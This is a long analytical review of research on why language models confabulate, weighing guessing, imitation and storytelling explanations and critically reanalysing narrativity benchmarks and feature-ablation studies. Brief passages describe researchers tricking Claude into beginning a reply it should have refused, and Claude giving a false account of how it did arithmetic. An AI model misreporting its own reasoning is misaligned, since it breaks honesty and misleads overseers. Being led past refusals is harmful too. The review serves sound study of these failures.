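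This mechanism doesn't require a story, since it controls whether the model answers, and the answer can be one word long. However, Lindsey and colleagues studied a few selected cases in one model, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features by unusually large amounts to affect the output, and switching on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

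Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) later studied more models, ten in all, in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They used questions without definite answers and questions about passages that lacked the information needed. Just before each reply, they compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an admission such as "Don't know". On average, the models leaned towards an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

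Researchers traced the models' preference for answering over abstaining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering tend to act in the earlier layers of the network, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small program trained on the activity of all these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding whether to answer. The components therefore carried useful information about missing knowledge that the models often did not use.

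That differs from Claude, where refusal is the default and familiarity turns it off. The ten models may work differently, or unanswerable questions may involve different mechanisms from unfamiliar names. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a signal that perfectly separated invented things, such as a country called Norlandia, from real ones, but pushed the model's output towards fabrication and away from refusal. All of these results count against the claim that models have no internal sign of missing information. They also suggest that a narrative impulse isn't needed, at least to explain why a model answers when it shouldn't.

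### Continuing the text, or playing the part

The guessing account explains little about the form of a false answer. A plausible reason for leaving a lighthouse could be one word, such as "Illness", or a paragraph about a hard winter. The imitation account is meant to explain why a model gives one rather than the other.

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character that fits the conversation so far. In one example, the chatbot plays 20 questions as the player who has thought of an object. A person would pick the object at the start, but a chatbot need not, and if the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Its replies resemble those of someone with an object in mind because the text of such a game usually continues that way. On this view, a chatbot that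 invents a source does so because it is playing a knowledgeable assistant, who would be expected to cite sources.

Claude's replies about Michael Batkin show how much its role affects whether it guesses. When Lindsey and colleagues removed the conversational format and gave the model only the opening of a sentence about the sport he plays, it continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. In its assistant role, the same model apologised and declined to answer. It had the same information about Batkin in both cases, but the setting changed which continuation was likely, partly because later training had taught the assistant character not to guess.

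Claude's account of its own arithmetic comes closer to storytelling. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths: one estimates the total and the other works out the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by simulating explanations that people had written. The reply is a false account of a sequence of steps, with the model as the main character, and imitation explains it without assuming any urge to make sense of events.

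Imitation can also make a falsehood coherent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers tricked Claude into starting a reply it should have refused to give. Claude refused only after finishing the sentence, because features that promote grammar and consistency pushed it to continue. In the same way, a model that has written that the keeper left because of his wife will tend to continue with something that fits, such as a doctor or a house inland. Kim and colleagues mention a similar "snowball" effect, in which models elaborate on a mistaken premise to stay consistent with what they have already written.

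### What kind of narrative is in the training text

If models imitate their training text, it matters how much of that text is narrative and of what kind. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* examined DOLMA, an open collection of over 3 trillion tokens for training language models. It scored passages on 11 dimensions:

- **Agency:** a character's point of view, emotion, thought, change of state and conflict.
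- **Setting:** concreteness, grounding in time, grounding in place and sensory detail.
- **Events:** whether events follow one another in time, and whether one causes or enables another.

The researchers rated 400 passages by hand, used a language model to label about 25,000, and trained smaller models on those labels. They then scored about 13.3 million three-sentence passages from 3.7 million documents and averaged the scores within each document.

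Most documents scored close to the minimum on all five agency dimensions. Grounding in time and place was more common, since web pages are full of dates and place names. The agency scores were low even though the sample deliberately favoured stories, with three-quarters of it coming from passages that a story classifier had rated above 0.5. The figures therefore don't show how common narrative is in DOLMA as a whole.

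Narrative qualities also varied across the 12 sources. Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books scored high on point of view and conflict but lower on grounding in time, while Wikipedia showed the reverse. Among formats, personal blogs, user reviews, comment sections and creative writing scored high on point of view. Tutorials were concrete but scored low on most other dimensions.

Even so, knowing a document's source helps little in predicting how story-like it is. On a scale where 1 means as varied as the whole sample, the average spread of scores within a source was 0.96. The spread was 1.09 for Reddit and 0.68 for Wikipedia.

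These results fit the imitation account in one respect. The training mixture contains many kinds of writing for a model to imitate, so a model trained on it could plausibly produce a false anecdote in a chatty exchange and a false date in an encyclopedia entry. But the study did not train models on different mixtures or test whether narrative in the training text affects a model's output, so it leaves open whether imitation causes story-like falsehoods.

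### Falsehoods with no story in them

Many fabrications have no characters, events or setting. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three were wrong. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Models also invent paper titles, as in the Karpathy example, and coding assistants sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist.

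*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* measured one such error by giving 57 models 200 made-up names of microbe species and asking them to assign each species to a group, with "NA" allowed for unknown species. The models assigned a nonexistent species to a group in 33.6% of 11,399 attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for the small model llama-3.2-3b-instruct, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

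GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the made-up microbe species as unknown but got about 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrong. The tests differ in several ways, and only the microbe test explicitly let the model say it didn't know. But the contrast also fits the familiar-name mechanism. An invented species gives the model nothing to recognise, while a question about a real politician may contain a well-known name and ask for a fact the model doesn't have.

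Guessing and imitation explain all of these cases without a narrative impulse. A birthday is arbitrary, so a model can't infer it from other facts, but a guess of "1 January" looks like a birthday. An invented reference looks like a real one, and an invented software package follows the naming conventions of real packages. Being better at telling stories would not make a model more likely to give a wrong date of birth.

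### What the storytelling view can reply

Sui and colleagues found only that hallucinated replies were more story-like on average, so wrong birthdays don't contradict their data. A defender of their view can say that the narrative impulse produces some hallucinations and other causes produce the rest. That is reasonable, but it would mean that confabulation in general isn't storytelling, and that developers could reduce errors in dates and references without endangering anything Sui and colleagues value.

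The defender can also question whether imitation is a rival explanation. Liu and colleagues describe growing support for a "narrative-first" hypothesis, on which human language emerged mainly as a tool for storytelling. If so, a model that learned to imitate language may have picked up narrative habits along with the grammar, and imitation would then be how models acquired the impulse. But models write their true answers in the same language, so an influence present in all language can't by itself explain why false answers are more story-like than true ones.

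A better reply is that the guessing account leaves "plausible" unexplained. It holds that a model without the facts gives a plausible answer, but not what makes one answer more plausible than another. For the lighthouse keeper, a sick wife may make a plausible answer because her illness supplies a motive and connects the two dates. Narrative could then be how models guess about people and their reasons, even though they guess birthdays in some other way. This version fits almost everything Kalai and colleagues found, but it needs evidence that models rely more on narrative when they lack the facts than when they have them.

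Guessing can produce a link between stories and falsehood without any such reliance, because stories contain more details. If each detail independently has a 95% chance of being right, a reply with two details is completely correct about 90% of the time, and one with ten about 60% of the time. Longer, more eventful replies would contain more errors even if the model wrote them the same way as short ones.

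The accounts therefore make different predictions about when falsehoods will be story-like:

| Account | When falsehoods should be story-like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | When the answer needs many arbitrary details about people and events | False replies stay more story-like than true ones with the same number of claims |
| Imitation | When the question and its setting resemble those of story-like human writing | Story form increases with missing information while the setting stays the same |
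| Storytelling | When the model lacks information that it needs to make sense of something | Missing information makes no difference to story form once the question, setting and number of claims are the same |

A user could ask a model why the keeper left by having it fill in a blank in a staff register, write a line for an encyclopedia or write a letter to his grandchildren. If the model is imitating each kind of text, it should give a bare reason in the register and an anecdote in the letter, whether or not it knows the truth. A test of the storytelling view would use only the letter, giving the model the real reason in one case but not the other and keeping the number of claims the same. If the letters written without the real reason were reliably more like stories, neither guessing nor imitation would easily explain the difference.

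## What the narrativity measurements show

No one seems to have run that test. The main evidence for the storytelling view is still the 2024 finding that hallucinated replies in three benchmarks scored higher for narrativity than truthful ones. To support a general claim about language models, the hallucinated replies should be falsehoods that models produced by mistake, and the truthful replies should be otherwise similar. Very few of the hallucinated replies are such mistakes, and there are reasons to doubt that the truthful ones are otherwise similar.

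### People wrote the FaithDial replies

FaithDial began as Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations between two people. One played a curious seeker. The other, the wizard, received a short Wikipedia passage and was supposed to use it in replying. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (*FAITHDIAL*, 2022) wanted cleaner data for training chatbots, so they hired online workers to check the wizards' replies against the passages and rewrite the faulty ones. The workers rewrote 21,447 replies, or 84.7% of the total. Sui and colleagues scored the original versions of all but two of these replies.

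The labels concern faithfulness to the passage, so a "hallucinated" reply may still be true. Unsupported opinions, feelings and personal experiences all count as hallucinations. In one conversation, the seeker asks whether the wizard surfs, but the passage only defines surfing. The wizard answers "I absolutely love to surf", and later mentions a hidden cove nearby with great waves. The annotators marked the first reply as partly hallucinated and the second as hallucinated, but a person wrote both, so they may be true.

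Replies like these are common. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had already audited Wizard of Wikipedia and found that 50.9% of its hallucinations were "disclosure", meaning the speaker revealed opinions, experiences, thoughts or feelings. The figures for two similar collections were 56.2% and 61.5%. The supported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia consisted almost entirely of objective information.

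A story classifier trained on Reddit posts would probably score many of the personal replies highly, because people on Reddit often tell stories about themselves. It might not score all of them highly, since "I love surfing" mentions a person and a feeling but no events. Sui and colleagues don't report narrativity by type of reply, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the personal replies. The published dataset labels the type of speech in each reply, so a researcher could check by leaving out the personal ones and comparing only unsupported facts with supported facts.

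The comparison between original and corrected replies has the same weakness. The workers had to write as a chatbot, which has no personal life. In the corrected conversation, the wizard explains that a virtual bot can't surf, then describes what surfers do. The rewriting removed a first-person narrator along with the unsupported content, so either change could have lowered the narrativity score.

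The truthful replies are also probably unrepresentative. According to the dataset's documentation, *A Faithful Benchmark for Information-Seeking Dialogue*, the field for the original reply is empty if that reply was already faithful. The 2,852 "truthful" originals are therefore probably replies that workers rewrote for other faults, such as poor grammar, ignoring the seeker's question or giving a bland answer like "That's nice". Roughly 3,900 replies that needed no rewriting would then be missing from the comparison. Bland replies are unlikely to contain much of a story, so this selection may have lowered the truthful average.

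### BEGIN and HaluEval

The replies that Sui and colleagues call BEGIN seem to come from the audit by Dziri and colleagues, which used a labelling scheme of that name. (A separate benchmark is also called BEGIN.) For each of three collections of conversations, experts labelled 200 human replies and 200 from each of three models. That makes 2,400 replies, very close to the 2,397 in Sui and colleagues' 2024 paper. If these are the same replies, models wrote about three-quarters of them. But the audit's percentages imply that about 68% of its replies were at least partly hallucinated, compared with 52% in Sui and colleagues' table.

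The models were GPT-2, from 2019, and two others of that era, DoHA and CTRL. When a user asked GPT-2 what it thought of cinematography, it claimed "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now". This is about the closest example in the data to what the storytelling view describes, a model inventing a past for itself. But Dziri and colleagues had trained GPT-2 on conversations in which people talked about themselves, so imitation explains the reply at least as well. GPT-2 hallucinated in 81% of its replies, compared with 62% for the people it learned from, and imitation doesn't obviously explain that difference. Dziri and colleagues suggest several possible causes, such as early mistakes leading to later ones and randomness in choosing words, but didn't test them.

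CTRL's training, by contrast, discouraged pronouns and rewarded agreement with the source, and it often copied large parts of the passage. It hallucinated in only 36% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, so a disproportionate number of the truthful replies in BEGIN may come from CTRL, which had learned to avoid "I" and "my". Some of the gap in narrativity could therefore come from CTRL's style being drier and less conversational than that of the other two models.

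For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to write plausible but false replies for 10,000 existing conversations. They showed it each conversation, the relevant facts and the true reply. ChatGPT wrote two versions of each false reply under different styles of instruction, then picked the more plausible one.

The instructions specified how to make the reply false. In 8,330 of the 10,000 cases, ChatGPT had to replace a name or other item with a very similar one. Li and colleagues gave it an example in which the true reply lists three films directed by Christopher Nolan, including *The Dark Knight*, and the false reply changes only the director's name, to Steven Spielberg. A swap like this shouldn't make a text any more story-like. There was also no gap to fill, because the right answer was in the prompt. These replies resemble confabulations, in the senses set out earlier,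 only in being plausible and false.

The regression therefore contains much less evidence about model errors than its totals suggest. Of the 29,851 replies it counts as at least partly hallucinated, people wrote 62% (in FaithDial) and ChatGPT wrote about a third on request (in HaluEval). Only the remaining 4% or so, from BEGIN, could be errors that a language model made without being asked to. People wrote some of those too, and the models that wrote the rest are now very old.

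### How large the differences are

Sui and colleagues report no effect sizes, but their published averages and spreads are enough to calculate them. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. For FaithDial:

d = (0.620 − 0.518) / 0.181 = 0.56

The table compares fully hallucinated replies with truthful ones. Its last column assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

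| Benchmark | Difference in average narrativity | Effect size (d) | Chance that a random hallucinated reply scores higher than a random truthful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.102 | 0.56 | 65% |
| BEGIN | 0.097 | 0.52 | 64% |
| HaluEval | 0.017 | 0.11 | 53% |

The effect is medium in the benchmark that people wrote and in the one that combines writing by people and older models. It is very small in HaluEval, where a newer chatbot wrote all the falsehoods.

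Even in HaluEval, the gap in average scores is too large to be due to chance with 20,000 replies, but hallucinated replies don't score higher across the whole range. The medians are almost the same, at 0.669 for hallucinated replies and 0.664 for truthful ones. The upper quartile, the score that a quarter of replies exceed, is higher for truthful replies, at 0.768 compared with 0.759. The hallucinated average is higher because fewer hallucinated replies have very low scores. This may be because ChatGPT wrote in a more uniform style than the many people who wrote the truthful replies.

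The regression needs a second look as well. As mentioned earlier, its number of observations matches all three datasets, not just FaithDial and BEGIN:

21,445 + 2,397 + 20,000 = 43,842

The coefficients confirm this. At the average narrativity of about 0.62, the published formula gives a 68% probability of hallucination, which matches the proportion of hallucinated replies in the three datasets combined. The proportion in FaithDial and BEGIN alone is 83%.

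The published figures also show how much narrativity adds to the prediction. Log-likelihood measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with values closer to zero indicating a better fit. A model that ignores narrativity and gives every reply the same 68.1% chance of being hallucinated would have this log-likelihood:

29,851 × ln(0.681) + 13,991 × ln(0.319) ≈ −27,454

Sui and colleagues report a value of −27,397.6 for the model that includes narrativity. That is an improvement of about 57 points out of 27,454, so narrativity explains about 0.2% of the deviance, the misfit left by the simpler model. In this pooled data, narrativity barely helps predict whether a reply is hallucinated.

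However, the pooled regression's figure of 0.2% understates the evidence for the storytelling view. HaluEval has the most story-like replies on average but the lowest proportion of hallucinations, at exactly half, because its builders paired every true reply with a false one. In FaithDial, the replies are less story-like and 87% are hallucinated. Pooling the datasets without adjusting for these differences hides part of the association within each one. By a rough estimate from the published averages and spreads, narrativity would explain about 4% of the deviance in FaithDial and in BEGIN, but still only 0.2% in HaluEval. Even 4% is a weak association, though it is about 20 times the pooled figure.

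### Other explanations for the gap

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and a longer reply has more room for people and events. *HalluCXR* (2026) found that when models interpreted chest X-rays, their hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters and their clean ones 402. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which tested two small models on factual questions, simple measures of answer length often detected errors as well as far more sophisticated methods did. One hypothesis in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) is that a model uses its most reliable facts first and has to add less reliable ones as the answer gets longer.

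Sui and colleagues don't report or control for length. The problem may be worst in HaluEval. When Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT for false answers and summaries, they limited these to about five words more than the true versions, but they set no such limit for dialogue. Replies in these benchmarks are short, though. A corrected FaithDial reply averages about 20 tokens, and *HalluCXR* found that length did not help predict hallucination among short answers to narrow questions. Length could account for some of the gap, but without the figures it is hard to say how much.

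The story classifier may not suit these texts. It scores more than three-quarters of the truthful HaluEval replies above 0.5, which would normally mean they are more likely to be stories than not, yet the replies in this dataset include plain statements about who directed a film. The comparison can still be useful, because a classifier can rank texts sensibly even if its scores are too high overall. But the high scores raise the possibility that the classifier is responding to a chatty tone or the word "I" as much as to narrative.

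A regression can adjust for some of these differences by including them as control variables. Sui and colleagues' regression has narrativity as its only predictor, so it does not control for length, topic, dataset, type of speech, or whether a person or a model wrote the reply.

The claim about coherence has even less support. The coherence regression leaves out the hallucination label, and its observations appear to include the 21,445 corrected FaithDial replies as well as the originals. Sui and colleagues had a coherence score for every reply, but they give no table comparing the scores of hallucinated and truthful replies.

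Such a table would also need careful reading, because Sui and colleagues count replies labelled "uncooperative" as truthful. These replies agree with the passage but don't fit the conversation. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 42% of CTRL's replies were uncooperative, often because it had copied the passage. Hallucinated replies could therefore look more coherent than truthful ones just because CTRL was bad at conversation.

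Some other results suggest that coherence doesn't depend on hallucination. Dziri and colleagues trained the same model, T5, on either the original Wizard of Wikipedia replies or corrected ones, then asked people to rate each version's faithful replies from 1 to 4. Training on corrected replies raised the average rating for cooperativeness, which includes coherence with the previous turn, from 2.97 to 3.63, and for engagement from 1.72 to 2.33. On two other collections of conversations, a version trained on the collection itself scored higher for cooperativeness. Still, removing the unsupported content did not lower either rating on the topics the model was trained on.

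### What a defender can say

Hallucinated text scored as more story-like in all three benchmarks, even though their builders produced the falsehoods in very different ways. In FaithDial and BEGIN, partly hallucinated replies scored between the fully hallucinated and the faithful ones. A defender of the finding can reasonably ask why unrelated flaws would all push the scores in the same direction.

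The three benchmarks are not all independent. FaithDial and BEGIN both draw on Wizard of Wikipedia, use the same labelling scheme, come from overlapping research teams and count personal disclosure as hallucination. Only HaluEval was built separately, and its effect is tiny, about a fifth the size of the others. The three results point in the same direction, but they are closer to two independent results than three.

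The defender has a better argument about disclosure: talking about one's own experiences is storytelling, so disclosure may not be a flaw in the data. GPT-2's claim to 15 years of photography would then be a perfect example of confabulation, and controlling for disclosure would remove what Sui and colleagues wanted to measure. I think this is right about GPT-2, but it doesn't help with FaithDial, where the wizard who loves surfing may have been telling the truth. It also narrows the claim considerably, from hallucinations in general to cases in which a chatbot pretends to have a life. A developer could easily discourage that habit without affecting the model's other errors, as the corrected wizard shows by reminding the seeker that bots can't surf.

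No published study seems to have repeated the scoring on new replies. The closest follow-up, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, uses FaithDial and BEGIN only for the switching-off experiment mentioned earlier. It notes that the available benchmarks capture hallucination in different ways, and recommends testing models on text they write freely.

### A test on current models

A useful first step would be to measure narrativity in the 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies to user requests that are already in HaluEval but that Sui and colleagues didn't use. Three people checked each reply, and they found hallucinations in 977. ChatGPT made these errors by itself, so comparing those replies with the other 4,023 would be more relevant than most of the 2024 data. The comparison would still have problems, because Li and colleagues kept only the requests to which ChatGPT gave the most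 varied answers, and stories were one of the most common topics. A request for a story produces story-like text whether or not the reply contains an error.

A proper test would use current models and factual questions that need an answer of several sentences. HaluEval 2.0, described in *HalluLens* (2025), could supply many of them, with 8,770 factual questions on biomedicine, finance, science, education and general topics. Researchers would ask each model the same question perhaps 20 times, then have fact-checkers mark every claim in every answer without seeing the narrativity scores. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, comparing them would hold the question, the topic and the author constant, which none of the 2024 comparisons did. Questions that a model always gets wrong would need a separate comparison.

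Narrativity would need a better measure than a Reddit classifier. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* had two language models rate passages on the three scales described earlier, and their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.83 with those of human readers, where 1 is a perfect match. The passages were typically about 100 words long, so researchers would have to check the ratings again on chatbot answers. They should also mark personal disclosures and analyse them separately, which would settle the argument about GPT-2's photography.

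Differences in answer length could distort the measured link between narrativity and falsehood in either direction. One way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did by dividing outputs into four groups by character count. Another is partial correlation, which measures how two things vary together after removing the influence of a third. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), one model's confidence had a correlation of −0.16 with the length of its answers, which shrank to −0.02 after the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right. The link between narrativity and falsehood might similarly vanish after controlling for length.

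If models tell stories when they lack facts, storytelling may make their answers longer, and controlling for length would hide part of a real effect. It would be best to report the results with and without the control. The share of claims that are false is also a better outcome measure than whether an answer contains any false claim, because an answer with more claims has more chances to include a mistake.

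The test would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, it would need about 390 right and 390 wrong answers for a d of 0.2, and about 1,300 of each for HaluEval's 0.11, assuming the answers are independent. If a model gets one answer in 20 wrong, collecting 1,300 errors would require about 26,000 answers. Fact-checking them all by hand would be expensive, but it would be feasible with automated help and human checks on a sample.

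Even a clear gap wouldn't show that missing information causes the story form. To test that, researchers would supply the missing fact in a random half of the runs, as with the letter about the lighthouse keeper, and check whether answers in the other half were more story-like. The general claim would have real support if wrong answers were more story-like across several current models, with the question and number of claims held constant, and if withholding facts increased the effect. If the gap disappeared under those controls, length and disclosure would be the most likely explanations for the 2024 result. If it remained only for questions about people and their reasons, that would support the narrower idea that narrative is one way models guess.

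## Whether a model's story-related parts produce its falsehoods

Another way to test the storytelling view is to switch off the parts of a model that are most active when it handles stories. If a narrative impulse produces confabulation, the model should then favour falsehoods less. If models only guess, switching those parts off should make little difference.

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Joshi, Dawson and Piper were the first to test directly whether a model's story-related parts produce its falsehoods. They found parts that clearly matter for stories, but switching them off improved results on only one of three tests of falsehood, and that improvement has other possible explanations.

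### Heads, neurons and features

A language model processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token (2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model), and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. In "Anna lost her key, so she", for example, a head might carry information about Anna forward to "she". Each neuron responds to certain patterns in only a single token's numbers and adds to those numbers when the patterns occur.

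Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also use sparse autoencoders, separate small networks that rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. As Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, explain, training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the original numbers and penalises it for using many entries at once. The entries are called features. Each has a fixed direction, and a strength that depends on the text:

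List of numbers ≈ constant + sum of (strength × direction) for all active features

Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its strength times its direction at every token, leaving everything else unchanged. They ablate a head or a neuron by setting its output to zero.

### Finding the parts that track stories

Liu and colleagues studied GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They had language models rate 13,530 five-sentence passages from 18 genres, including fables, memoirs and legal texts, for agency, event sequencing and world building. They then correlated the average activity of every head, neuron and feature with the narrativity ratings, and kept those with a correlation of at least 0.5. These included 2,529 features in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, roughly 0.6% and 0.1% of the features available. Three of Gemma's heads and 28 of Llama's also qualified.

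Some of these features respond to recognisable parts of a story. Neuronpedia, a public website that automatically generates descriptions of features, labels one in Llama "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences". But a Gemma feature for punctuation and sentence endings had one of the higher correlations with narrativity, at 0.86, perhaps only because stories have shorter sentences than court opinions. Within a single genre, the selected features' typical correlation with narrativity was below 0.3. Some decline is normal because passages of the same genre vary less, but the drop suggests that many features partly track genre.

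### What happens to stories without them

Removing any part of a model can harm it, so Liu and colleagues also ablated random sets of the same size. In all three models, ablating the selected components raised prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and raised it most on story-like text.

Gemma and Llama then wrote stories and explanations on 90 topics, with five wordings of each request. Ablating the selected features lowered the ratings of the generated text by 1.0 to 1.9 points on the five-point scales, depending on the model and the dimension. Random ablation lowered them by less than half a point. Ablating the selected neurons had a smaller effect than ablating the features, and ablating the selected heads had little more effect than ablating random ones.

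When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, for example, the intact Llama wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car and hits a pothole. Without its agency features, it began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience" and then described the first step. Removing the agency features also lowered the stories' event-sequencing scores by about 2.0 points, while removing the event-sequencing features lowered them by only 1.6, so the three dimensions are not independent.

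Broken text doesn't seem to explain the low ratings. Some of the text was broken, including an answer that repeated "Metamorphosis is a process of change" over and over, but the drop was about as large when Liu and colleagues left out the most repetitive results. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama texts without knowing which ablation had produced which, and judged the text from random ablation more story-like in 78.

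Story comprehension also declined. On XStoryCloze, which asks a model to pick the right ending for a short story, English accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama relative to random ablation. Gemma also got worse in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but Llama did not. Both models did slightly worse on CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday narratives, but neither did worse than with random ablation on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

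Liu and colleagues warn that it would be circular to conclude from these results that models use narrative to make sense of the world. If the tests of sense-making are about stories, damage to the story-related parts will lower the scores whether or not the model uses those parts for anything else. The results are good evidence that they identified the story-related parts, but testing the storytelling view requires tasks that aren't about stories.

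### Three tests of falsehood

Liu and colleagues used three benchmarks for this. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, FaithDial pairs unsupported human replies with corrected ones, and BEGIN contains supported and unsupported replies from older dialogue systems. (BEGIN here seems to be the separate benchmark of that name, not the replies that Sui and colleagues scored.) For each item, they gave the model the candidate answers and calculated the probability it assigned to each, adjusted for length. The model got an item right if the true or supported answer scored higher than the others.

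If confabulation depends on storytelling, ablating the story-related features should raise all three scores. The table gives the changes relative to random ablation, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Benchmark | Score by chance | Intact Gemma | Intact Llama | Change in Gemma | Change in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 22.6% | 25.0% | 28.9% | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | 50% | 67.6% | 68.0% | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
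| BEGIN | 45.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

Only the TruthfulQA results matched the storytelling view's prediction. Of the 817 questions, Gemma answered about 23 more correctly and Llama about 20 more. On BEGIN, neither model changed by more than chance could explain. On FaithDial, Gemma got worse, and Llama's small decline could be due to chance.

The FaithDial result is the hardest to reconcile with the storytelling view. The gap in narrativity between hallucinated and corrected replies was largest on that benchmark, with the hallucinated replies scoring higher, so a model with a weaker preference for stories should have shifted towards the corrected replies. Gemma instead shifted towards the hallucinated ones. One possible reason is that the story-related features also help a model keep track of who said what in a conversation, which it may need to match a reply to its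 source.

The gains on TruthfulQA are also statistically fragile. Making more comparisons makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance, and Liu and colleagues did not correct for this. A standard correction for the six comparisons in the table lowers the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to about 0.008. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the TruthfulQA gains have p-values of about 0.01 and 0.03, so neither would meet that threshold, although Gemma's decline on FaithDial, at about 0.001, would. Two different models improved by similar amounts on TruthfulQA, which is some reassurance, but they answered the same questions.

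Ablating heads or neurons didn't support the storytelling view either. It had no clear effect on TruthfulQA scores, and Llama's FaithDial score was 1.2 points lower after ablating its story-related neurons than after ablating random ones.

### What the gain on TruthfulQA could mean

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed the *TruthfulQA* benchmark to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false statements that are likely continuations of the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The model learned this superstition from people, so repeating it isn't confabulation in the gap-filling sense or in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. *TruthfulQA*, the one benchmark that moved in the predicted direction, therefore mostly tests something many researchers wouldn't call confabulation.

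Some of its questions are also about fiction. When asked how to defend yourself against a suspected vampire, GPT-3 recommended inviting it in and staking it. If the ablated features help a model recognise and continue fiction, removing them could easily make that answer less likely. The imitation account explains this at least as well as the storytelling view, since the falsehood comes from stories that people wrote.

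The gain could even come from a change in the style of answer the model chooses. Liu and colleagues used the original multiple-choice format, and TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could theoretically score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* recommends a version with only two choices, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, separated that version's true answers from its false ones with 68.9% accuracy using six surface features of the wording, such as negation, hedging and length. Negation helped most, probably because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. A model without its story-related features might choose dry denials over colourful claims more often, and so score higher without being any better at telling true from false. A simple check would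 be to rate how story-like each candidate answer is and see whether the gain disappears where the true and false answers are rated equally.

Removing the selected features might also have raised the TruthfulQA score by weakening the model in general. In 2021, larger models usually did worse on TruthfulQA because they had learned human misconceptions better. Removing random features controls for this only in part, since they may matter less to the model than the selected ones. But removing the selected features barely affected the OpenBookQA score, which is evidence against broad damage. The 2021 pattern also may not hold for newer models, since the highest scorers are now often the most capable.

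### Choosing an answer and writing one

All three benchmarks measure which of several fixed answers a model finds more probable. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck and a 1% chance of writing that it just breaks into pieces. If ablation swaps those two figures, the item changes from wrong to right. But the model would write something else 97% of the time, and the benchmark provides no information about whether that would be true. (The real scores also adjust for length.)

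Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in probability towards the true answer doesn't show that a model would hallucinate less in practice. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue more broadly, in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, that multiple-choice tests are poor at testing generation and don't match how people use models. This matters especially here because the storytelling view is about what models make up, and a model that only ranks two sentences someone else wrote can't make up a detail like the lighthouse keeper's sick wife.

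Suresh and colleagues did test free writing, by having Gemma 2B-IT, an earlier Gemma model trained to follow instructions, summarise 1,006 articles. Another program scored each summary for unsupported content from 0 to 1. When they suppressed the ten features in one layer that best predicted a high score, the average score among the worst quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of that drop may be because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average whenever something changes. More importantly, they chose the features for predicting hallucination, not for tracking stories, so the experiment doesn't test whether narrative was responsible.

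Another of their results is closer to the storytelling view. When they shuffled the words of a text, a small language model activated more features than for the original, up to 81 more on average in one layer. They interpret this as the model imposing structure on input that has little of its own. That resembles sense-making, but the structure need not be a story. They found the same pattern in an image model when they shuffled pieces of the pictures.

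### Parts that predict falsehood

Other researchers started from the falsehoods and looked for the parts of the model that produce them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could help predict whether it would hallucinate. In Llama-3.1-8B, these neurons predicted errors on trivia questions with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for random neurons. On questions about invented things, they did worse than random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B but worked well in the other five models.

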